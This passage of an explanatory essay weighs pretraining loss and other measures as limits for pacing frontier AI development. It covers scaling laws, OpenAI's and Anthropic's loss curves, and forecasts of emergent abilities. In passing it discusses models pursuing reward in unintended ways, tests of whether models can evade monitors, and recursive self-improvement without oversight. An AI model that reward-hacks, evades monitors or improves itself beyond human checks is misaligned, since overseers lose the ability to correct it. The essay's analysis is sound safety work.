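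That check is missing for harm from a new kind of drug. *Industry seeks clarity, flexibility, harmonization in guidance for QSP approach* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes the industry's comments on the June draft. The trade group PhRMA objected that comparing a model with independent data may be impossible when nobody has tested the drug's mechanism in humans. It asked the FDA to accept biological plausibility, other kinds of experiment and checks during the early trial instead. AbbVie, a drug company, warned that the first few volunteers may respond too variably to show whether a model is right. Moderna wanted more direction on how large a response counts as a minimal effect.

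PhRMA is right that the data do not exist, and a regulator that insisted on them would block every drug that is the first of its kind. But a plausible mechanism lets a developer predict the point at which a drug becomes harmful without showing how far off that prediction could be. Until trials show this, the developer still has to allow for the error by starting with a low dose and raising it in small steps.

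## Pretraining loss: OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves as a basis for limits

Drug developers predict how much of a drug will reach the blood much better than they predict the harm it will do. Similarly, AI developers can often forecast a new model's pretraining loss, its average error in predicting unseen text, before they begin a large training run. They are much worse at forecasting what a model with that loss will be able to do.

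In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies limit their models partly by loss. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) with his own company's loss curve and three objections. Companies rarely publish such curves, and these two give outsiders a first chance to judge whether loss could serve as a distance variable.

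### How loss falls as compute grows

A model's loss falls as its developer spends more compute on training, but each increase helps less than the one before. Researchers describe the pattern with a scaling law:

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *aC*^(−*b*).

*L* is the loss and *C* the training compute. *E* is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because text is never fully predictable. For example, no amount of training would let a model reliably predict a surname that a novelist invents. The other term is the reducible loss, which shrinks by the same proportion every time compute rises tenfold. The values of *a* and *b* depend on the model's design, the text it learns from, the training method and how developers divide compute between a larger model and more text.

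Developers find the three unknowns by training small models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that runs using 1, 10 and 100 units of compute end with losses of 2.70, 2.40 and 2.19. The first tenfold increase lowered the loss by 0.30 and the second by 0.21, which is 0.7 times as much. If every later drop is also 0.7 times the one before, the drops still to come are 0.147, 0.103 and so on, and they add up to 0.49. The floor is therefore 2.19 − 0.49 = 1.70, and the law is

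*L* = 1.70 + *C*^(−0.155).

For a run 10,000 times larger than the biggest of the three, the reducible loss is 0.49 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.12, so the developer should expect a loss of 1.82.

A small measurement error can spoil the forecast. If the third run had ended at 2.20 instead of 2.19, the same arithmetic would have put the floor at 1.80 and the forecast at 1.88. An error of 0.01 in one small run would have changed the forecast for the large run by 0.06. Developers therefore use more than three runs and keep the recipe as constant as they can.

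Developers can extend a loss curve over a factor of 10,000 in compute, further than any flight tester would extend a damping curve, because loss has followed the same kind of curve over a very wide range. Their confidence comes mostly from that record. Theorists have proposed reasons for the shape, but developers still get the numbers by fitting the curve to data, much as pharmacologists use an exponent of 0.75 for clearance because it has usually worked.

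### Forecasts of loss from 2020 to 2023

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI made scaling laws well known with their 2020 paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that loss fell as a power of model size, amount of text and compute, and some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The exponent for compute was about 0.05, so ten times the compute lowered the loss by about 11%. Their formula had no minimum loss above zero, although they noted that the trend had to level off eventually.

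They also worked out how to spend a larger budget. With ten times the compute, their results favoured a model about 5.4 times larger, trained on only 1.9 times as much text. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and disagreed. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), they concluded that model and text should grow in step, each by a factor of about 3.2. One of their fits gives each its own term:

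*L* = 1.69 + 406/*N*^0.34 + 411/*D*^0.28,

where *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text.

Gopher, DeepMind's largest language model at the time, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.99. Hoffmann's team used roughly the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives 1.94. Chinchilla beat Gopher on most tests of ability. Anyone who had forecast Chinchilla's loss from its compute and the older recipe would have expected too high a loss and underestimated the model, which is the more dangerous error when the concern is dangerous capabilities.

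OpenAI made the best-known forecast of loss with the training recipe held fixed. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how staff fitted a scaling law with a floor to smaller models trained by the same method, each using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's run began, without using any of its results. GPT-4's final loss, measured on OpenAI's own codebase, fell almost exactly on the curve. The report shows this on a chart but gives no figure for the error.

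Unlike many flutter predictions, this forecast was fixed in advance and then checked against the result. A company that trains many models can repeat the check each time and build up a record of its errors, as AstraZeneca did with drug exposure. But the forecast covered only the loss. Particular abilities need not improve as smoothly, and some have seemed to appear abruptly.

### OpenAI's curve and the proposed limits

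Pachocki published the loss of 13 OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, measured on the same company code that was not in their training data. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the main values as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models.

Loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability a model assigns to the correct next token, so e^(−*L*) is the geometric mean of that probability. A seemingly small drop in loss from 0.99 to 0.91 raises this mean from 37% to 40%. Most tokens in a program are easy for any of these models, so the improvement probably comes mainly from the hard ones.

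Pachocki also connects loss to abilities. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further "transformative capabilities" between about 0.70 and 0.68. He wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that would serve as a kind of hold point. They would commit not to cross a limit until "our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior achieves a certain concrete milestone".

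Loss has advantages over most evaluations as a measure of progress. A developer calculates it directly from the model's probabilities, so the result doesn't depend on finding the right prompt or tools. It also has no top score for models to reach. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) observes that loss has remained informative while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Unlike a limit on compute, a limit on loss would also cover models that improve through more efficient training. This matters because, as *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, far fewer than outsiders had assumed.

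*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki himself concedes: loss is hard to compare between companies, it is not tied to evaluations that anyone could act on, it does not reflect advances outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

The unknown floor makes it hard to say how large a step is. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.65, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove more than half of the reducible loss. If the floor were 0.30, the same fall would remove about an eighth. A reactor crew can tell when it is halfway to criticality because 1/*M* has a known end point at zero. An AI developer who measures a loss of 0.76 can tell how far the loss has fallen since GPT-3.5, but has no known end point from which to work out how much further it can fall.

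The problem of comparing OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves seems easier to solve. Each company measures loss on its own code and in its own tokens, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared. Larsen and colleagues, who write for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think a reasonable third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. The set would have to stay secret, since a model that had seen it in training would score too well.

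### Why OpenAI's loss began to fall faster

Cotra and colleagues fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026. Loss would take 2.7 years to fall from 0.76 to 0.70 at the first rate, and less than five months at the second.

A scaling law alone gives no reason to expect the fall in loss to speed up. If compute grows by a constant factor each year, loss should fall by less each year, as in the invented example above. If the fall speeds up, either compute has grown much faster than before, the training recipe has improved, or something must be wrong with the measurements.

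A chart of loss against date cannot show whether OpenAI used more compute or found a better recipe. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says he would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. On that chart, the new models would lie further along the old curve if OpenAI had only used more compute, and below it if OpenAI had found a better recipe. In the invented example, a recipe that cut the reducible loss by 30% at every scale would lower the loss as much as using ten times the compute.

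OpenAI may also have been recovering from earlier failures. In a LessWrong comment, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the company tried and failed for two years to scale up pretraining. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, the company fixed its training problems, applied two years of accumulated improvements and then used computing power it had previously been unable to use well. gw calls this the hypothesis that others have to beat, without claiming that it is certainly true.

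OpenAI's figures fit this account fairly well. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that pretraining loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. If the slow years were a failure, 0.022 a year was not a natural rate of progress, and 0.156 a year includes some catching up that OpenAI cannot repeat. The steep line also covers less than a year, which is little to base a forecast on.

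OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz relays a concern that the published loss figures may not correct for this. For example, a passage of code might come to 250 tokens under the old tokenizer, and a model might have a loss of 0.90 per token, or 225 in total. If the new tokenizer cuts the same passage into 225 longer tokens, an equally good model will have a loss of 1.00 per token. Without a correction, the change would hide real progress in the earlier years and make the later acceleration look sharper. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the problem.

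Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but grants that it is possible, because OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small.

A worse possibility is that AI assistance has already contributed to the fall in loss, in which case the steep line could get steeper. AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, and Pachocki thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, could come as soon as 2027. If gw is right, however, the line should soon flatten. The published points fit both accounts, which lead to very different forecasts.

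The break may have surprised only outsiders, who had just a trend over time to extrapolate. OpenAI could run small tests of each new recipe and fit a new scaling law, as it did for GPT-4, so it may have predicted the loss of each 2026 model accurately before training it. Outsiders could check this if OpenAI published its forecasts along with the results.

### Models with equal loss and unequal abilities

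Since 2024, changes in pretraining loss have not matched the growth in AI capabilities, which is evidence against using loss to measure closeness to dangerous capabilities. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability. The best explanation was the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. Developers train these models with much more reinforcement learning, and the models work through a problem at length before answering. They started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly moved during most of that period.

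In 2026, by contrast, loss broke its trend but two capability indices did not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use many tokens of output. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, but most hard tasks require a long chain of tokens. A model could therefore become much better at predicting single tokens and only somewhat better at producing long chains. METR published the idea as a research note, which gets less review than its reports.

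The pace has changed twice, and each change was clear in one kind of measure but faint or absent in the other. Airspeed and damping can also change separately, but flight testers have an equation that connects them.

Kaplan made the same point with individual models. He used Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Epoch AI compares the index to Elo ratings in chess. It gives each model a single number for its capability and each benchmark a number for its difficulty, then looks for the values that best explain all the scores together. In a related index for mathematics, the probability that a model of ability *θ* answers a question of difficulty *d* is

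1/(1 + e^(−*s*(*θ* − *d*))),

where *s* is how sharply success rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. Because models share many benchmarks, the method can place an old model and a new one on the same scale even if the old one fails everything that the new one finds challenging. Epoch AI set the scale of its mathematics index to match, so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150.

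Faisal and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) report these figures from Anthropic's comparison:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, yet their scores differ by up to 22 points. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let o3 through. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with nearly identical losses and scores of 130, 133 and 140.

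The table also gives some support for using loss to predict capability. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are both ordinary chat models, without the heavy reinforcement learning that produced o1 and o3, and the one with the lower loss scores 10 points higher. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and accepts that developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A better pretrained model may also gain more from later training, in which case loss would matter even to a developer who relies mainly on reinforcement learning.

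But Faisal concludes that a model's loss usually shows the least it can do. To set a safety margin, a developer needs an upper limit on the model's capability, which loss does not provide.

Pretraining loss leaves part of the process unmeasured, as the detectors at Fort St. Vrain did. It reflects only the first stage of training and stays level while the model's abilities grow in the second, reinforcement learning. The reactor's operators knew from theory what curve to expect, but AI developers have no theory of how much ability reinforcement learning will add to a given pretrained model.

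They could try to make the margin wide enough to cover it. Based on the figures for GPT-4o and o3, the margin would have to be at least 22 points, which is more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Even that might be too small, because it covers only the gain OpenAI had achieved by the time of o3, and later gains could be larger. A company using a limit with so wide a margin would probably have had to stop years ago.

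### How a limit on loss could go wrong

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could, at almost no cost, change how they train a model so that its loss looks worse but the model is no weaker. A company facing a limit on loss would benefit from doing this, whereas flight testers have no reason to want their instruments to show a false distance to flutter.

Larsen and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives Z a probability of zero, and because −ln 0 is infinite, its loss is infinite on any text that contains a Z. The model could still be extremely capable. A subtler version raises the loss by a finite amount. Suppose one token in a thousand is of a particular rare kind, and a company trains its model to give such tokens a probability of e^(−100). Each one adds 100 to the total loss, which raises the average by 0.1. That is more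 than the gap between 0.76, where the breakthroughs in mathematics began, and 0.70, where Pachocki expects further changes.

An auditor who looked at the loss on each token would notice this at once. Other cases are less clear, because a company might have good reasons to change its tokenizer or to train a model to predict several tokens at a time, and either change could alter the loss. Larsen and colleagues therefore want competent technical auditors who can read the training code and data, and who might train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. They expect egregious gaming to be noticed, but concede that it may sometimes be unclear what counts as gaming.

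The third objection also applies to honest companies. A limit on how far they may lower their pretraining loss would give them a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could still improve their models. Kaplan considers this the riskier kind of training, because a model rewarded for success may learn to pursue the reward in ways nobody intended. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, each a task with a way to score attempts. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

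The argument is plausible, but its strength depends on what companies would do without a limit. They already invest heavily in reinforcement learning, and a ban on larger pretraining runs would not by itself make their training environments worse. The danger is greater if a company makes up for a weaker pretrained model by training it much harder on tasks with poor scoring. Pachocki's proposal also mentions measurements other than perplexity, so it could restrict reinforcement learning too.

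Research would also continue while a limit was in force, leaving companies with improvements they had discovered but not yet used, which Larsen and colleagues call an overhang. If OpenAI's researchers kept finding improvements that lowered loss by 0.156 a year, a six-month pause would leave a reduction of 0.078 unused. The first model trained after the pause could then make that reduction in one large step instead of several smaller ones, which is what staged testing is meant to avoid. A company could also break the agreement and catch up quickly, or someone could steal the unused methods.

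Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because a pause would provide more time even if faster progress follows, and companies could lift the limit gradually. They would like it more if it also restricted research on better pretraining methods. They are more worried that pretrained models may already be good enough for further reinforcement learning alone to produce an AI system better than the best human AI researchers, a possibility they find plausible. That system could then build even more capable systems despite the limit, so a dangerous capability could arise with no change in pretraining loss.

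### The measures Anthropic would add

Kaplan wants to keep publishing loss and to collaborate on shared measures. He would combine loss with three other measures, which Faisal describes as a capability score for the finished model (such as the Epoch Capabilities Index), direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Kaplan also proposes placing outside auditors inside the companies to check the figures for models that the public cannot use.

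A capability score for the finished model would have flagged o3, because it includes the effects of reinforcement learning. But a developer gets that score only after training, whereas a forecast of loss is available before the run begins. The score is also an average over many benchmarks, so a model might acquire one dangerous skill without changing it much. Epoch AI's fourth measure shows how much the choice of tasks matters. It showed no acceleration on an index of unusual machine-learning problems, in which models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI notes that the other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easy.

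The tests of evading monitors come closer to measuring a named failure. A team could define the failure as, for example, completing a forbidden task without setting off a particular monitor, and then measure how often each model does this. The result would depend on the monitor as well as the model, which is appropriate if the team wants to know whether supervision still works.

Kaplan is most concerned about recursive self-improvement without human oversight, in which AI systems build more capable successors and nobody is in a position to check or stop them. The estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research addresses this failure. It is somewhat like a measurement of *k* in a reactor, because both concern how strongly each generation contributes to the next. A nuclear chain reaction sustains itself once *k* reaches 1, but researchers have not established how large the speed-up must be before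 AI self-improvement sustains itself, or whether there is a sharp threshold at all.

According to 凤凰网, Kaplan thinks these measures could support a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait for some time after training a new frontier model before using it internally to develop stronger AI. The wait would give them a fixed period to test the model before it could influence its successor. Faisal reports that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks in late November because of similar concerns.

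### The missing point of failure

Suppose a company's best model has a loss of 0.76, and small runs with the planned recipe predict 0.72 for the next one, give or take 0.01. The next model's loss should therefore be no lower than 0.71. In the inequality *x* + *s* + *e* < *f*, the company knows its present position (*x*), the size of the step (*s*) and the likely error in that step (*e*). It could check these values against its earlier forecasts, and it could stop the run early if the loss fell faster than expected. This would satisfy a reactor operator, but the company has no value for *f*, the loss at which a dangerous capability begins.

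The connection between a loss of 0.76 and breakthroughs in mathematics does not supply a limit. OpenAI identified that value after its model had produced the results. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The value could still be useful for the next model if the connection held, but GPT-4o and o3 show how much a company can change a model's abilities at a fixed loss, so it would apply, at best, to models with similar reinforcement learning.

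AI developers could get around this by using two distance variables, as flight testers do with equivalent airspeed and Mach number. They could record pretraining loss together with some measure of later training, and look for the combinations at which a defined ability appears. For example, they could give a series of pretrained models the same reinforcement learning and test each for its ability to find and exploit a certain class of software flaw. With enough models, they might predict the loss at which the next one would succeed half the time, and record how far off they were. The prediction would hold only for that reinforcement learning, just as a scaling law for loss holds only for a given pretraining recipe.

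Larsen and colleagues argue that a limit does not need a known point of failure. They believe that companies should slow down now because alignment, security and society's preparations are all inadequate, and that any limit that actually slows progress would serve this purpose. This is a reasonable case for a limit, and it resembles the case for a fixed factor such as the 15% flutter margin. But aviation regulators had decades of experience with aircraft, and they apply their margin to a flutter speed that engineers have calculated for each design. A limit on loss chosen today would rest on a judgement that development is going too fast. It could provide more time, but it would not measure how close present models are to danger.

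OpenAI has a chance to do better with Pachocki's window of 0.70 to 0.68, because it published the window in advance. But "transformative capabilities" is too vague to be proven wrong. Before training a model in that range, OpenAI could make the prediction testable by naming the abilities it expects, the tests that would detect them and the amount of reinforcement learning involved. At METR's steeper rate, a company at 0.76 would reach the window in about five months.

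## Sudden gains on tasks: predicting abilities a smaller model lacks

Pretraining loss averages over many tokens, and very few of them depend on any one ability, such as adding three-digit numbers, so a model can gain that ability with almost no visible effect on its loss curve. Developers who want to forecast the ability have to test for it directly, but small models often score no better than chance on such tests, which leaves no trend to extrapolate.

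The damping of NASA's test wing also showed no trend until late in the test, but flight testers could calculate a flutter speed from a model of the wing. AI developers have no such model, so researchers have looked for other measurements that change while test scores are still flat.

### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and collects dozens of examples. On a test of simple arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations. Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10²³, so the threshold depended on the model family as well as the task. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models trained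 with about 10²² operations or fewer scored about as well as chance, while those trained with 30 to 50 times as many did far better.

GPT-3's developers had already misread flat scores. Their largest model did no better than chance on a test of word meanings, and they suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general type, with about eight times as much compute as GPT-3, and it scored better than chance.

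In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the scoring. They found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model rates the correct option highest.

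Under exact matching, if a task has *n* steps and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Success at each step | Success on a ten-step task | Success on a thirty-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | less than 0.0001% |
| 80% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% | 4% |
| 95% | 60% | 21% |

A model whose success rate on each step rises from 50% to 80% has improved a lot, but its score on thirty-step tasks is still close to zero. A smaller rise, from 80% to 95%, takes it from failing almost 90% of ten-step tasks to completing most of them.

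Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested this account on GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Scores for exact answers jumped as the models grew, but the number of wrong digits in the same answers fell smoothly. The researchers also wrote more test questions and found that even the small models were sometimes exactly right. A short test would usually miss this, since a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions.

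The reply shows that a jump on a graph is poor evidence of a sudden change inside a model, and that a score of zero is poor evidence that an ability is absent. The jump can still be dangerous, because the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters. An intruder who gets past nine of a network's ten defences, for example, has not reached the data. But if an attacker can easily retry and recognise success, the danger begins well before the jump. With a 0.1% chance of success per attempt, a thousand attempts would give about a 63% chance of at least one success.

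### Turning partial credit into a forecast

If a harmful task consisted of ten equal and independent steps, the success rate per step would be a good distance variable. Developers could measure it in models that never complete the task and extrapolate it to larger ones. They would also know where to set a threshold, because a model needs a 93.3% success rate at each step to have an even chance of completing all ten.

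The forecast would have to be precise. If developers predict a 90% success rate per step, give or take 3 percentage points, the success rate for a ten-step task could be anywhere from 25% to 48%. The relative error grows with the number of steps.

Real tasks also have steps of unequal difficulty. Suppose a model succeeds 99% of the time at each of nine steps and 1% of the time at the tenth. Its average is 89%, which would imply a 32% success rate on the whole task if every step were equally hard, but it completes the task only 0.9% of the time. Once it succeeds at the tenth step as often as at the others, its success rate on the task rises to about 90%. An ability that depends on one hard step can therefore appear suddenly even when developers give partial credit, unless they also track that step separately.

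Assuming that the steps are independent can also cause a more dangerous error, which is to underestimate the model. A model might succeed at each step half the time because it understands the whole problem in half its attempts and none of it in the others. It would then complete the task 50% of the time, not the 0.1% predicted by assuming independence. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge that the steps are not independent in practice, though their approximation reproduced the general shape of the published curves.

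Giving partial credit on multiple-choice tests has worked less well. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models by the probability they gave to the correct answer and by the squared error of their probabilities. On MMLU and a similar Chinese test, both measures began to improve only after pretraining loss fell below a certain value, just as accuracy did.

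*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason why results on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict. A model has to give the correct option a higher probability than each of the wrong ones listed, and the probabilities of those wrong options also change as models grow. For example, if the probability of the correct option rises from 2% to 4% while that of a wrong one rises from 1% to 5%, the larger model chooses the wrong answer even though it gives the correct one a higher probability than the smaller model did.

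On a test of school science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer was strongly correlated with compute for about 90% of the questions. When the researchers measured the correct option's probability relative to the other options, the correlation was strong for only about 40%. Using squared error instead of accuracy did not restore it. The 2023 argument is therefore more convincing for arithmetic than for exams. Wei and colleagues had already seen a limit to it in 2022. On six tasks, loss on the correct answers improved while the scores stayed flat, but they could not use the loss to predict the scale at which the scores would begin to rise.

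### Identical training runs with different abilities

Two models of the same size, trained the same way on the same data, can end up with different abilities. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models to add long numbers, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. They tested the models on numbers longer than any in training. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that had not. The groups remained distinct when the researchers used a continuous measure of error.

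As the models grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. Training only one model at each size could have shown a smooth rise or a sudden jump, depending on the random seeds.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in Qwen2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. They reset its last layer 80 times with different random values and trained each copy further. Some copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter version scored near zero on MMLU because they could not follow the test's format, while others scored at least the 25% expected from guessing. All copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored about 25% or higher. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that the same ability appeared at different points in different training runs, and on average earlier in larger models.

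A forecast of an ability near its onset should therefore give a probability. If 30% of training runs at some size would produce a model with a dangerous ability, a developer who trains one model has a 70% chance of finding nothing, and would learn little about the next run from that result. Companies can afford many runs of a small model but usually only one of their largest.

### How often small models predict larger ones

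Developers can avoid some of these problems by combining evidence from many models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) described about 100 public models from different families by a few general capabilities. Several abilities that had been called emergent then followed a smooth S-shaped curve, and small models were enough to predict it. The same approach used GPT-4's results on simpler tests to predict how well it would do as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps.

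In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with pretraining loss on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, performance fell as models improved, rose and fell, jumped, or was too noisy or showed too little trend to be useful. The researchers classified each task with its whole curve in view. A forecaster who has only the early part of the curve would find it harder to tell which tasks will improve predictably.

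Small changes in a test can also change the trend. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, improved steadily in one team's experiments but rose and fell in another's, which offered fewer answer choices. A fitted curve that predicts scores on one version of a biology or hacking test may therefore fail on the next.

Part of the unreliability comes from poorly tuned small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with as few as 4 million parameters and varied settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step. They could not see a scaling law for loss when they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. They also rely on earlier evidence that models with equal loss have equal abilities if they learned from the same text, even when nobody could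 have predicted those abilities. That evidence is about pretrained models, so it is consistent with the large gap between GPT-4o and o3, which came from later training.

### Finetuning a weaker model to find the onset

All these forecasts work best once performance has begun to rise. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to predict when that rise would begin, using only models that still score at about chance. Their method uses finetuning, which is further training on examples of one task. A finetuned model shows the ability at a higher pretraining loss than a model given only a few worked examples in its prompt. Finetuning on more examples allows still weaker models to show the ability.

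They describe the score on a task by

score = *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*,

where *L* is the pretraining loss, *B* the score from guessing, *E* the loss at which the score begins to rise and *A* how quickly it rises. The onset *E* depends on the number of finetuning examples *D*:

*E*(*D*) = *k*(log *D*)^*α* + *C*.

The researchers finetune weak models on different amounts of data, fit all the unknowns together, and then extend the curve down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers and *α* = 1, that the onset comes at a loss of 2.3 with 6,400 finetuning examples, 2.2 with 1,600 and 2.1 with 400. Each fourfold cut in the data lowers the onset by 0.1. Three more such cuts leave about 6 examples, so the model should gain the ability without finetuning at a loss of about 1.8.

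Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. They fitted the curve to copies of the 3-billion-parameter model saved at different points in its training, and compared the predicted onset with the actual onset in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. With all the copies, the predictions for all four tasks were within 0.1 units of loss of the true onset. They then removed the most heavily trained copies to see how early the method would have worked. The lead below is the compute of the first model with the ability divided by that of the best model used in the earliest successful forecast.

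| Test | What it measures | Lead in compute |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday reasoning | 1.9 times |

Forecasts from still weaker models missed, some by a wide margin. On GSM8K, one forecast failed between two that succeeded, so the figure of 3.9 is somewhat generous. The standard for success was also loose. By the researchers' conversion for another model family, lowering the loss by 0.15 is equivalent to increasing model size from 70 billion parameters to about 325 billion. A miss of 0.1 could therefore mean misjudging model size by a factor of nearly three, though many of the errors were much smaller.

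The method gives both *f*, the predicted onset, and *e*, a probability range around it, which pretraining loss alone could not provide. But it works only up to a fourfold increase in compute. Snell and colleagues contrast this with a forecast of GPT-4's performance on certain tasks from models with a thousandth of its compute, though smaller models could already do those tasks to some extent. To stay within the finetuning method's range, a company would have to increase compute by less than fourfold between models, and by less than twofold for a task like CommonsenseQA.

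They also made one forecast that they could not check. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The researchers estimated from finetuning experiments that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but they did not have a larger model trained on the same data to test this. They warn that the method may not work for models with a different architecture or training method, and that finetuning may be less effective for an agent that has to combine many skills.

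### The best score for a given amount of compute

A safety margin should allow for the most capable model that someone could make, not only the average one. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated how high a model pretrained with a given amount of compute could score on each of six tests after further training. They used about 5,000 existing results and 2,000 new ones, covering models from 2022 to 2026.

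They did not use the record score, because one odd result could distort it. Instead they estimated the score that only 2% of models at a given level of compute exceed. Their fit penalises a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, so the curve settles where about 2% of models lie above. They gave it an S shape:

best score = *y*₀ + *H*/(1 + e^(−(*a* + *bz*))),

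where *z* is the logarithm of compute, *y*₀ is the lowest score and *H* the height of the rise. At 10²⁴ operations, the curves give 54% on the hardest problems in a mathematics test called MATH and 42% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

The researchers divided the models into four periods up to March 2025, fitted the curve to one period and checked it on the next. The curve still fit newer models on GPQA, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and two reasoning tests, BBH and MuSR, where the share of newer models above it stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 2%. The limit rose over time on MATH and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated best score on MATH rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, compared with 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro.

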